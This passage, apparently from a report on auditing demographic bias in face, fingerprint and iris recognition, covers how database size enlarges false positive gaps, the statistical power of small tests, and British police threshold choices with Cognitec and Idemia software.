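| Second search algorithm (1:N) | East Asian men: 1 in 2,000 | East European men: 1 in 200 | 10 |

The Innovatrics algorithm had a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000. An agency that relied on that rate would expect one false match for every 450 or more that occur among older Nigerian women. The nominal rate is less certain, since the chart of men quoted above gives 1 in 24,000 for young Polish men with the same algorithm and threshold. Using that rate instead would lower the ratio to 333.

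The second search algorithm has a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with the most false positives among East European men. An auditor can't assume that the groups with the highest rates in NIST's overall findings will have the highest rates with a particular product. NIST's advice since 2019 to "know your algorithm" applies to the exact version in use, and Grother warns agencies about the risk of keeping old versions.

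Some developers have done much better. NIST's guide highlights one search algorithm for which no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of East European women. The French company Idemia said in 2022 that one of its algorithms had near-identical false match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* cites NIST results from June 2023, in which the company's algorithm missed less than 0.65 per cent of genuine pairs in every group at an overall false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Paravision also says that its highest false match rate for any group was lower than any other developer's. Companies choose which results to advertise, but NIST also reports that some developers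 have addressed the gaps since 2019, so a buyer can reasonably reject a product with a hundredfold gap.

### How a database search enlarges a gap

A database search multiplies even a tiny false match rate by roughly the number of people stored. When the rate differs between groups, NIST's 2022 note gives this approximation for a person from group i:

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) for group i is approximately the sum, over all groups j, of the false match rate (FMR) between groups i and j multiplied by the number of people from group j in the database.

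NIST illustrates how false positives can differ between groups with an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex in the database gives a false positive in 20 per cent of searches for women who aren't in the database, and in 0.8 per cent for men. (This is an approximation that is less accurate at high rates, and the exact formula gives 18 per cent for women.) If an agency searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, it can expect about 208 false positives. About 200 of these, or 96 per cent, would come from searches for women, who make up a fifth of the database.

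The false match rates in this example differ by a factor of 100, but the false positive rates differ by a factor of only 25, because the database holds four times as many men. The agency's choice of whom to search for can then widen the gap in the number of people affected. If it searches for 4,000 women and 1,000 men, it can expect 800 false positives for women and 8 for men, a ratio of 100 again. If the database holds no women, women get no false positives in this example, however badly the algorithm tells them apart. An error gap therefore does most harm when the affected group is common both in the database and among the people searched for. Who gets searched for often depends on where an organisation puts its cameras. FAS notes that the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in disproportionately non-white communities.

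NIST's own search test shows how much the database matters. It runs 858,098 high-quality photographs against border pictures of about 350,000 people, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST highlights false positive identification rates (FPIRs) that are about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. At the test's threshold, the rate for East Asian women means that about two in five searches return a wrong candidate.

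Dividing each FPIR by the number of people from that group in the database gives a rough false match rate per comparison. By this measure, the ratio for East Asian women falls from 200 to about 60, and the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. Most of the difference between the two ratios came from the make-up of the database. For this reason, NIST warns that its search results can't be carried over to other databases. A police force whose records contain many West African women could see a gap much larger than a factor of 19.

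The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. Most search algorithms work that way, but a significant minority do not. Some of these adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search. Others arrange the templates in a graph, a network that links similar faces, and compare the new face with only part of it. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows, and the differences between groups shrink too. In 2019 Grother and colleagues detected no false positive gap in some highly accurate search algorithms.

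Such designs also make an audit harder, because a score may depend on everyone in the database as well as on the two faces being compared. Its meaning can then change when the agency adds or removes people. Deleting a person can also be difficult. The auditor has to test the search algorithm, because one-to-one results from the same company may show gaps between groups that the search algorithm doesn't have.

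### Separating the camera from the algorithm

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests both cameras and matching algorithms, supplied by different companies, in its Biometric Technology Rallies. In these trials, several hundred volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint. Testers record whether each camera delivered a usable image of each volunteer, and then whether each algorithm recognised the person in it.

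Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups walk through such a checkpoint. The camera captures usable images of 990 people from group A and 950 from group B, and the algorithm recognises 99 per cent of the people in those images. The system therefore misses about 20 people from group A and 60 from group B. In group B, about 50 of the misses occur because the camera captured no usable image, and only about 10 because the algorithm failed to recognise someone. A new algorithm would hardly help group B, and a test on the stored images would find no gap, since the algorithm works equally well for both groups.

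Paravision reports that its algorithm correctly identified every volunteer in the 2021 and 2022 rallies, across gender, race and skin tone. This shows that a system can recognise cooperative people from all these groups in controlled conditions. However, the company is reporting its own results, and they cover only missed matches. An algorithm can identify every volunteer and still have false match rates that differ widely between groups, a difference that would be hard to measure in a trial of this size.

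Without such a breakdown, people often blame the wrong component. NIST complains that people who write publicly about bias in face recognition often don't say whether the detector, the camera or the algorithm caused it.

### Fingerprints and irises

False match rates seem to differ much less between groups for fingerprints and irises than for faces. According to NIST's 2022 note, experts widely consider the rates for both to be roughly the same for all demographic groups. If so, someone who isn't in the database being searched has about the same risk of a false match whatever their group.

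Fingerprints do have a missed match problem. Manual work wears down finger ridges, and skin becomes drier and less elastic with age, so scanners often get poorer prints from labourers and older people. As with badly lit faces, the algorithm has less detail to compare. An agency that uses fingerprints to control access to benefits may therefore turn away more older people and manual workers, even if false match rates are equal across groups. An audit by sex and ethnicity alone could overlook this.

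In results from March 2026, NIST used a statistical model to test how well sex, race and eye colour predict misses in 311,452 iris searches. The model's McFadden R² was 0.0000438, on a scale where 0 means the traits do not help to predict misses at all and values approach 1 as prediction becomes perfect.

Such a low value needs careful interpretation, because rare events are always hard to predict. If two groups of equal size had miss rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent, knowing a person's group would give an R² of only about 0.01, even though one group has twice the misses. That is still more than 200 times the value NIST found, so any gap between sizeable groups must have been small. The analysis covered only black and white people, because the samples for other races were too small, and it did not include age.

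### Whether balanced training data removes the gap

If algorithms confuse people from groups that were rare in their training data, developers should be able to fix the problem by collecting more balanced data. The best evidence for this comes from algorithms developed in China. In 2019, a number of them had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, the opposite of the general pattern. Grother's talk includes a later example, submitted by the Chinese company CloudWalk in December 2020. These results rule out the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart. They do not show that training data was the only reason, because outsiders have not seen the companies' training data or methods.

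Linghu and colleagues trained networks on a public collection of more than 1.3 million images of over 28,000 people, balanced across four ethnic groups. They found, as earlier researchers had, that balancing the data did not by itself produce the fairest system and could reduce overall accuracy.

Their explanation is that balancing mainly affects average scores, while false matches come from the few pairs of strangers with the highest scores, such as the top 3 in 100,000. Suppose pairs of strangers score 20 on average in each of two groups, and the scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 11. At a threshold of 60, the first group has about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons and the second has about 14, more than four times as many.

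Linghu and colleagues therefore changed the training method as well. In the version that improved results most consistently, the network is repeatedly shown the ten most similar-looking strangers from a person's own ethnic group and learns to make their templates less similar. This reduced the gaps more than balanced data had and kept accuracy competitive. The experiments covered only ethnicity, and a data set with equal numbers from four ethnic groups may still contain few women over 65.

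Some gaps may also have causes that no data set can remove. Apple warns that its Face ID system is more likely to confuse children under 13, because their distinct facial features may not have fully developed. More photographs of children could help an algorithm use the differences between their faces, but wouldn't make those faces more distinct. It is unclear whether something similar contributes to women's higher false match rates. That gap was consistent across algorithms in 2019, which could reflect such a cause or the under-representation of women in most developers' data.

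More diverse training data probably helps narrow the gap in error rates between groups, and developers have good reason to collect it. However, a government buyer cannot determine how large the remaining gap is from a vendor's assurance that its training data is balanced.

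## How large a test must be to show equal treatment

Testers may find no significant gap between groups because the error rates are nearly equal, or because they recorded too few errors to reveal a gap. By convention, a difference is significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the true rates were equal, is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.47 means equal rates could easily have produced the result. Often, very unequal rates could have produced it too, so a high p-value is not evidence of equality.

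### Seven false alerts

The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight Apollo 4 shows why this distinction matters. The 401 volunteers made 3,988 recorded walks past police cameras, about ten each. To measure false positives, the laboratory searched the volunteers' faces against about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so every alert on a volunteer was false. The photographs included 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.

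| Threshold | False alerts | People affected | Rate, everyone | Rate, Black women | Rate, Black men | Rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, one Black woman, one Black man and one Asian man set off all seven false alerts. The published rates imply that the woman, one of 60 Black women in the test, set off five of them, on about half of her walks. The laboratory found no significant difference across the six groups of ethnicity and gender at this threshold (p = 0.47), but the difference was significant at threshold 50 and below.

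The relative gap did not shrink as the threshold rose. Black women had 4.2 times the overall rate at threshold 45, 5.1 times at 50 and 4.9 times at 55. The seven alerts at 55 are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, but nothing in the table suggests that the gap closes between 50 and 55. The number of alerts fell from 21 to 7, which made a significant result less likely.

### The criteria for "equitable"

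The laboratory calls a system equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups doesn't matter in real use to the people affected. It judges this partly against police guidance that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) should be below 1 in 1,000. Police watchlists are much smaller than the test's watchlist of 180,000, so the laboratory divides the measured rates by 10 for a watchlist of 18,000 and by 100 for one of 1,800.

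By these criteria, threshold 55 was equitable with both watchlists. Threshold 50 was equitable only with the smaller one, because about 1 in 375 Black women would set off a false alert with the larger. A gap that is not statistically significant passes without any check on its consequences. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the laboratory's report on NEC software tested with the same footage, uses the explicit rule that a system performs equitably if the variation between groups is not statistically significant.

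The rule about significance makes small tests easier to pass, although it is reasonable to ask whether a gap matters in practice. With 40 volunteers instead of 401, the laboratory would have recorded perhaps two false alerts at threshold 50, and the software would almost certainly have passed at that threshold too. The rule also doesn't show how close threshold 55 came to the limit. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women is 1 in 1,200, and two standard errors above that is 1 in 400.

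Readers can easily mistake a non-significant gap for proof of fairness. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary for the public, reports that differences at thresholds 55 and 63 were "not statistically significant" but doesn't give the number of alerts. The Metropolitan Police cited the 2023 test as evidence of fairness. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the academic Pete Fussey objected that the sample was too small to support the force's claim.

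The force also called an imbalance in its live results not significant, in a report quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 1 time in 18, and if a quarter were, about 1 time in 2,400.

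### Statistical power

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives 80 per cent as a typical target. Power rises with the size of the difference and the number of independent observations. Power can be extremely low when errors are rare, because an auditor learns about an error rate mainly from the errors.

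Suppose the true FPIR is 1 in 1,000 for one group and 1 in 10,000 for another, and the auditor observes 600 independent walks in each group, as many as Black women made in the Corsight test. There is a 55 per cent chance that even the group with the higher rate will have no false alerts. If the lower-rate group has none, the difference is statistically significant only if the higher-rate group has at least six. The chance of six or more is below 1 in 20,000, so almost every system with this tenfold gap would pass.

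### What zero errors can show

At threshold 63, the volunteers set off no false alerts at all. The rule of three gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after such a result. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An auditor who sees no errors in n trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

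The rate at threshold 63 could be as high as 0.08 per cent if all 3,988 walks were independent trials, or 0.75 per cent if each volunteer counted only once. For Black women alone, the upper limits are 0.5 and 5 per cent.

With a watchlist of 18,000, the limits for all volunteers become 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 1,300. The laboratory expects a rate below 1 in 20,000 at this setting, which is lower than both limits. That figure matches the estimated rate at threshold 60, and a higher threshold can only reduce false alerts, but the estimate is based on two alerts set off by one woman.

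### Why ten walks by one person are not ten trials

A volunteer who resembles someone in the database will still resemble them on the next walk. Some people are much more prone to false matches than others. In the tests with still photographs, Mansfield found one volunteer who resembled five people in the database closely enough to score above 0.6, and could not explain why.

A standard formula converts repeated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

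effective number = total walks / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of walks per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If ρ is 0, every walk counts in full. If it is 1, ten walks by one person are worth no more than one.

In the Corsight results at threshold 55, the published standard error of the overall rate is 0.13 percentage points, about twice what independent walks would give. The 3,988 walks therefore provided as much information as roughly 1,050 independent ones. The same calculation at threshold 40 gives about 1,200. If the figure were similar at threshold 63, the absence of false alerts there would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

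Having each volunteer walk 100 times instead of ten would have added little, giving the equivalent of about 1,250 independent walks. Doubling the number of volunteers, at ten walks each, would have doubled the effective number of walks.

### Intervals for rare errors

The laboratory accounts for the repetition by calculating each volunteer's error rate and then comparing the groups' averages of those rates. This correctly treats the Black women as 60 observations instead of 600. However, its significance tests assume that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when 59 people have an error rate of zero and one has a rate of 50 per cent. For white people at threshold 55, the method gives an error rate of 0.00 per cent with a standard error of 0.00 per cent, which implies no uncertainty even though the sample was only 168 people.

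Many biometric researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw people at random from the sample, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, until they have a new sample of the original size. They recalculate the error rate, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. For Black women at threshold 55, the range is about 0 to 2.5 per cent, because more than a third of the new samples leave out the one woman with false alerts and a few include her three times. For white people the range is 0 to 0, because the original sample contains no errors to draw.

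Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested six methods of computing confidence intervals on simulated data with 50 people and five images each. In one example, two algorithms had identical true error rates, but three of the methods would have led a user to think one was worse. Bootstrap intervals often missed the true rate when errors were rare. Only the Wilson interval, adjusted for repeated use of the same people, contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time in all conditions.

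When there are no errors in n independent trials, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.36 per cent for 1,050 trials. If people are tested more than once, the auditor has to adjust the interval for how similar each person's results are. An auditor who finds no errors can't estimate that similarity from the same results and has to get it from elsewhere, such as from results at a more lenient threshold.

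Estimating a low error rate precisely takes far more data than most tests have. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, calculate that the number of comparisons needed to estimate an error rate to within 10 per cent of its true value is about 370 divided by that rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 3.7 million comparisons. Whatever the rate, a test of the required size would produce about 370 errors, whereas the Corsight test produced seven at threshold 55. Fallahi and colleagues assume independent comparisons, so a test that uses the same people repeatedly needs more of them.

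### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. The laboratory published 16 p-values for demographic differences at thresholds 40 and 55. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56 per cent.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, here 16, which gives about 0.003. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/16, to limit the share of false findings among the differences declared significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) recommends it for audits of many separate groups. Under this method, all four of the laboratory's false positive gaps at threshold 40 remain significant, but a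 difference in recognition between ethnic groups (p = 0.043) does not.

The choice of test can matter as much as the correction. At threshold 55, the software recognised 94.3 per cent of the Black men on the watchlist and 86.5 per cent of the white men. The test across all six groups gave p = 0.15. A direct comparison of these two groups gives p of about 0.002, or about 0.04 after correcting for the 15 pairs an auditor could have picked. Some of this gap may come from the test conditions, since more Black volunteers attended on the day when recognition was best.

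The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, because a stricter significance threshold makes real differences easier to miss. This was the cautious choice where a non-significant gap counts as a pass, since a correction would have made the software easier to approve.

### Requiring proof that a gap is small

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any gap between groups is small enough to tolerate. Drug regulators have long used it to check that a generic medicine works like the original. Huang and Hooker (2026) apply it to car insurance in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The auditor first fixes the largest tolerable gap, called the margin, and then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the true gap. The system passes if the whole interval lies inside the margin and fails if it all lies outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient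 information", which does not count as a pass.

The table applies this method to the Corsight results for Black women and white people. The margin, chosen for illustration, is 0.1 percentage points, or one extra false alert per 1,000 walks, to match the police guidance. The intervals are approximate. At thresholds 50 and 55 they are somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the rate for white people as exactly zero.

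| Watchlist | Threshold | Gap and 90% interval (percentage points) | Equivalence verdict | Laboratory's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 55 | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.22) | Insufficient information | Equitable |
| 18,000 | 50 | 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.55) | Insufficient information | Not equitable |
| 18,000 | 40 | 0.99 (0.62 to 1.37) | Fail | Not equitable |
| 1,800 | 55 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.02) | Pass | Equitable |
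| 1,800 | 50 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | Pass | Equitable |
| 1,800 | 40 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | Insufficient information | Not equitable |

Some tests still pass under this method. With a watchlist of 1,800, the data are enough to show that Black women would have at most a few extra false alerts per 10,000 walks at threshold 55. With a watchlist of 18,000, they are not enough to show that the gap is within the margin, so the test does not support the laboratory's use of the word "equitable".

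The verdict depends on the margin, which is a policy decision. When both error rates are low, a margin in percentage points can allow a very large ratio between them. Huang and Hooker therefore require insurers to meet limits on both the difference and the ratio. Under that rule, the passes in the table at thresholds 50 and 55 would become "insufficient information", because there were no false alerts among white people and so no useful ratio can be calculated. Huang and Hooker also insist that the auditor fix the margin before seeing any data, because an auditor who has seen the data could pick a margin that gives the verdict they want.

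With millions of comparisons, almost any gap is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. Equivalence testing avoids this problem. Under it, more data makes it easier for a fair system to pass, because the confidence interval narrows around a gap close to zero.

Auditors disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Tang and colleagues distinguish formal certification of a violation, which requires strong evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance, from early screening, which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real gaps. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors test for unfairness, while developers might reverse the hypotheses to show that their own model is fair. A regulator seeking a penalty should have to prove the violation, but an agency that wants to scan the public should have to prove that the gap is tolerable, because the agency decides how large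 its test will be.

### How many people it takes

The formula from Singh and colleagues, with equal groups, a 0.05 significance level and 80 per cent power, is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For false positive rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the formula gives about 10,650 independent people in each group. With that many people, the auditor would expect about one false alert in the first group and eleven in the second. For 90 per cent power, the formula gives about 14,260 people per group. This approximation works less well for rare events, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. If volunteers walked ten times each and their results were as repetitive as in the Corsight test at threshold 55, about 4,000 people per group would be enough, which is still far more than the 60 Black women the laboratory had.

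Showing that two rates are equal takes even more people. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and the auditor wants to show that the rates differ by less than 1 in 10,000. The auditor would need more than 100,000 independent people in each group.

No laboratory could recruit that many volunteers for a street test, which explains much of how the laboratory designed its test. It used a watchlist ten times the largest size it considered for real deployments, which makes false positives ten times as common. Detecting the same tenfold gap then takes about 1,060 independent people per group, or about 400 walking ten times each. Lenient thresholds reduce the number needed even more. At threshold 40, the false positive rates were 10.24 per cent for Black women and 0.24 per cent for white women, a gap that about 75 independent people per group would usually reveal. The Cognitec test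 that Quinn describes in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* also showed a gap between Black and white people.

Testing at low thresholds is therefore a good way to find out whether an algorithm has a gap. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told MPs that the NEC software showed a bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that he did not believe the police used those thresholds. The Corsight software showed the same pattern when tested on the same volunteers. Such a result should be treated as a warning that the gap may persist at higher thresholds, where the test is too small to show whether it does. An academic field study of the Corsight software did find a significant difference, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

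There are also good reasons to rely on volunteers. About 132,000 other people walked past the cameras during the five deployments, but Mansfield discarded their matches because nobody knew who they were. The laboratory could be sure who the volunteers were, and they had agreed to let their images be used in later tests. It recruited most of them through agencies for film extras, photographed each one and logged every walk, so using ten times as many volunteers would have been expensive. Mansfield also mentions the project's limited length and the difficulty of keeping a stable group of participants.

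Mansfield suggests a cheaper way to check for false positives. When the laboratory used the NEC software to search still photographs of the volunteers, 11 of the 17 people with high-scoring false matches were Black, a proportion similar to the 22 of 33 in the video. Police could therefore test a particular watchlist before a deployment, using still photographs of many thousands of people known not to be on it. This would measure false positives at the threshold they intend to use, and they could keep the expensive street trials for measuring missed matches.

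## Setting the threshold

An agency that knows each group's error rates still has to decide where to set the threshold. British police faced this decision in 2024, after a test showed that the software they use to search custody photographs returned the wrong people far more often for some groups than for others. They raised the threshold, lost most of their possible matches, and lowered it again the following month.

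### How the gap moved

British police forces use Cognitec's software to compare probe images, which come from security cameras, phones and social media, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. They ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A false positive mainly endangers the stranger whose custody photograph resembles the probe, because the police may treat that person as a suspect.

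In its October 2025 report on the software, the National Physical Laboratory gave both kinds of error for each group. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women, it was 9.9 per cent. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was only 87 per cent for Black people, compared with 91 per cent for white people and 98 per cent for Asian people. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into errors per 1,000 searches.

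| Group | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | False positives at 0.90 | Misses at 0.80 | Misses at 0.85 | Misses at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 30 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 31 |
| Asian men | 53 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 170 |
| White women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 32 | 79 |
| White men | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 95 |

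At a threshold of 0.80, the software found at least 98.6 per cent of the people it should have found in every group, so nearly all of the inequality was in false positives. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but Black people had six times as many misses as Asian people.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 also shifted much of the burden of errors from Black women to Black men. Black men had few false positives at 0.80 but the most misses at 0.90. The difference in misses between Black men and Black women fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), while the differences between the three ethnic groups were significant.

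These two gaps harm different people. A suspect whom the software misses usually loses nothing and may benefit. A miss harms the victim of the crime, or a vulnerable person whom the police are trying to identify. The figures therefore support a higher threshold if protecting innocent people comes first, but a higher threshold also causes more misses.

### Raised in September, lowered in October

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written parliamentary answer by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). Police chiefs learned of them that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the order in October, the month ministers first heard of the problem. The public found out in December 2025,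 a few days after the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, whose *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) complains of the delay.

The forces complained that using the software, once an effective tactic, now "returned results of limited benefit". Council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. According to the documents, the change reduced bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

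Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches also waste police time. The campaign group Liberty called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected officials who oversee the forces, also objected that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

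The fall from 56 to 14 per cent means that 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a potential match. It does not show who was right, because the published figures do not include how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost 79 correct matches per 1,000 mated searches. If police pictures gave the same results as the volunteers' photographs, and both police thresholds lay in that range, at most 79 of the 420 lost matches would have been correct. The rest would have been wrong candidates, and losing them would have been a benefit.

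But police pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a higher threshold would remove more correct matches than the test suggests. The forces could have measured this loss by repeating old searches that had led to a confirmed identification and counting how many failed at the new threshold. Without that count, they had evidence that the number of leads had fallen but didn't know how many useful ones they had lost.

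Ministers justify the lower threshold on the grounds that a person reviews every potential match. Police must also find other evidence before acting on a match. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. The police inspectorate has since examined these searches, and iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026) reports that the people who decide whether a match justifies a police visit do not always seem to have clear instructions.

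The police could also have replaced the algorithm. The choice that police chiefs faced in 2024 was so unattractive partly because their software was old. Cognitec released the version they use in 2020 and has upgraded it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says the upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. In NIST's tests, Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 per cent for a 2018 version to 0.5 per cent for one submitted in 2024.

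### From 180,000 photographs to 19 million

In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 gave an FPIR of 0.2 per cent overall and 1.2 per cent for Black women. The national database, with about 19 million images, is 106 times as large as the test database. If searches behave as independent comparisons, the rate there is

FPIR in large database = 1 − (1 − FPIR in test)^(size of large database / size of test database).

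The overall rate then rises to about 19 per cent, the one search in five mentioned earlier, and the rate for Black women to about 72 per cent. With the 16.5 million records that POST reports, the two rates would be about 17 and 67 per cent.

The 72 per cent figure is probably far too high, because it assumes that the national database has the same demographic make-up as the test database. Black women made up a sixth of the laboratory's balanced database, but they are a much smaller share of the people police arrest and photograph. Since most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, a better estimate scales only with the number of images of Black women.

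Suppose Black women account for 1.5 per cent of the 19 million images. That gives 285,000 images, or 9.5 times as many as in the test, and

1 − (1 − 0.012)^9.5 ≈ 0.11.

About 11 per cent of searches for Black women who aren't in the database would then return a wrong candidate. This result is based on an assumed share of 1.5 per cent. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, Black women make up about 1 per cent of the six groups, which would give an FPIR of about 7 per cent. A share of 3 per cent would give an FPIR of about 20 per cent.

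Even the lower estimates depend on other assumptions. They count only same-group images, which leaves out false matches with the other 18.7 million. These are individually rare but could add up. The formula also assumes that custody photographs and probes are similar to those in the test, and that a search works like a series of independent comparisons, which is not always true. The 1.2 per cent figure comes from only 60 women and roughly seven false positives, and the laboratory considered the differences at 0.85 too small to test for significance.

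The make-up of the database can also change which group is worst off. The next table applies the same-group calculation to the rates at 0.80, assuming each group's share of the national database equals its share of those arrests.

| Group | Test FPIR at 0.80 | Assumed share of database | Estimated FPIR with 19 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 7.2% | 92% |
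| Black women | 9.9% | 1.0% | 49% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 8.6% | 20% |
| White women | 0.1% | 13.3% | 8% |

Black women had the highest false positive rate in the test, but Asian men would have the highest in this database because it contains about seven times as many images of them as of Black women. The ratio between the rates for Black women and white women would fall from 99 to about 6, although both groups would have many more false positives than in the test. The same estimate can't be made for white men because the test found no false positives for them at this threshold. If their true rate in the test were 1 in 10,000, it would rise to about 4 per cent in this database, which would include 13 million images of them.

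These rates are illustrations, not measurements of the national system. To get real rates, the police would need to test non-mated searches on the real database, or at least publish how many images of each group it holds.

### A replacement with a perfect score

The Home Office plans to replace Cognitec's algorithm with one from Idemia. Its *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) describes the Cognitec algorithm as the one in use and Idemia's as "intended to be used" in a new national service. In an answer of 25 March 2026, also titled *Police*, the minister, Jones, said that police would test the new service in the coming months and that the results would inform decisions about a rollout. The UK Parliament has published an undated letter asking whether police were still using the old algorithm outside a pilot. There is no public confirmation that Idemia has since replaced Cognitec nationally.

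Idemia's test results were much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 volunteers and almost the same database as the Cognitec test. In 3,513 mated searches, the correct person always came first, with a score of at least 3981. In 3,914 non-mated searches, no wrong candidate scored above 3051. Any threshold between 3052 and 3981 therefore gave no errors of either kind for any group.

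On photographs of the same people, Cognitec could eliminate false positives only by missing 8 per cent of the people it should have found, while Idemia could eliminate them without missing anyone. This is strong evidence that the trade-off police faced in 2024 was not inherent in face recognition. Still, the test on these photographs left out much of what police need the software to do.

The volunteers' faces were large and sharp in the photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Photographers retook blurred pictures and those in which a volunteer's eyes were closed, though volunteers could pose as they liked for selfies. The laboratory collected the photographs in 2022, so the test also provides little evidence about recognising someone from a custody photograph taken ten years earlier. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*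 reports that a review in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for face matching. With worse pictures, genuine matches could score below 3981, and the range of error-free thresholds could shrink or disappear.

A larger database would raise the lower end of that range, because more strangers could resemble the probe. In the test, Idemia's FPIR fell from 10 per cent at a threshold of 1860 to 1 per cent at 2343. If it continued to fall tenfold for every 483 points, it would be about 1 in 25,000 at a threshold of 3500. With a database of 19 million images of the same mix, the FPIR at that threshold would be about 1 in 240. If the test were repeated with that database, the highest wrong score would be around 4,000, slightly above the lowest genuine score, so no threshold would be free of errors.

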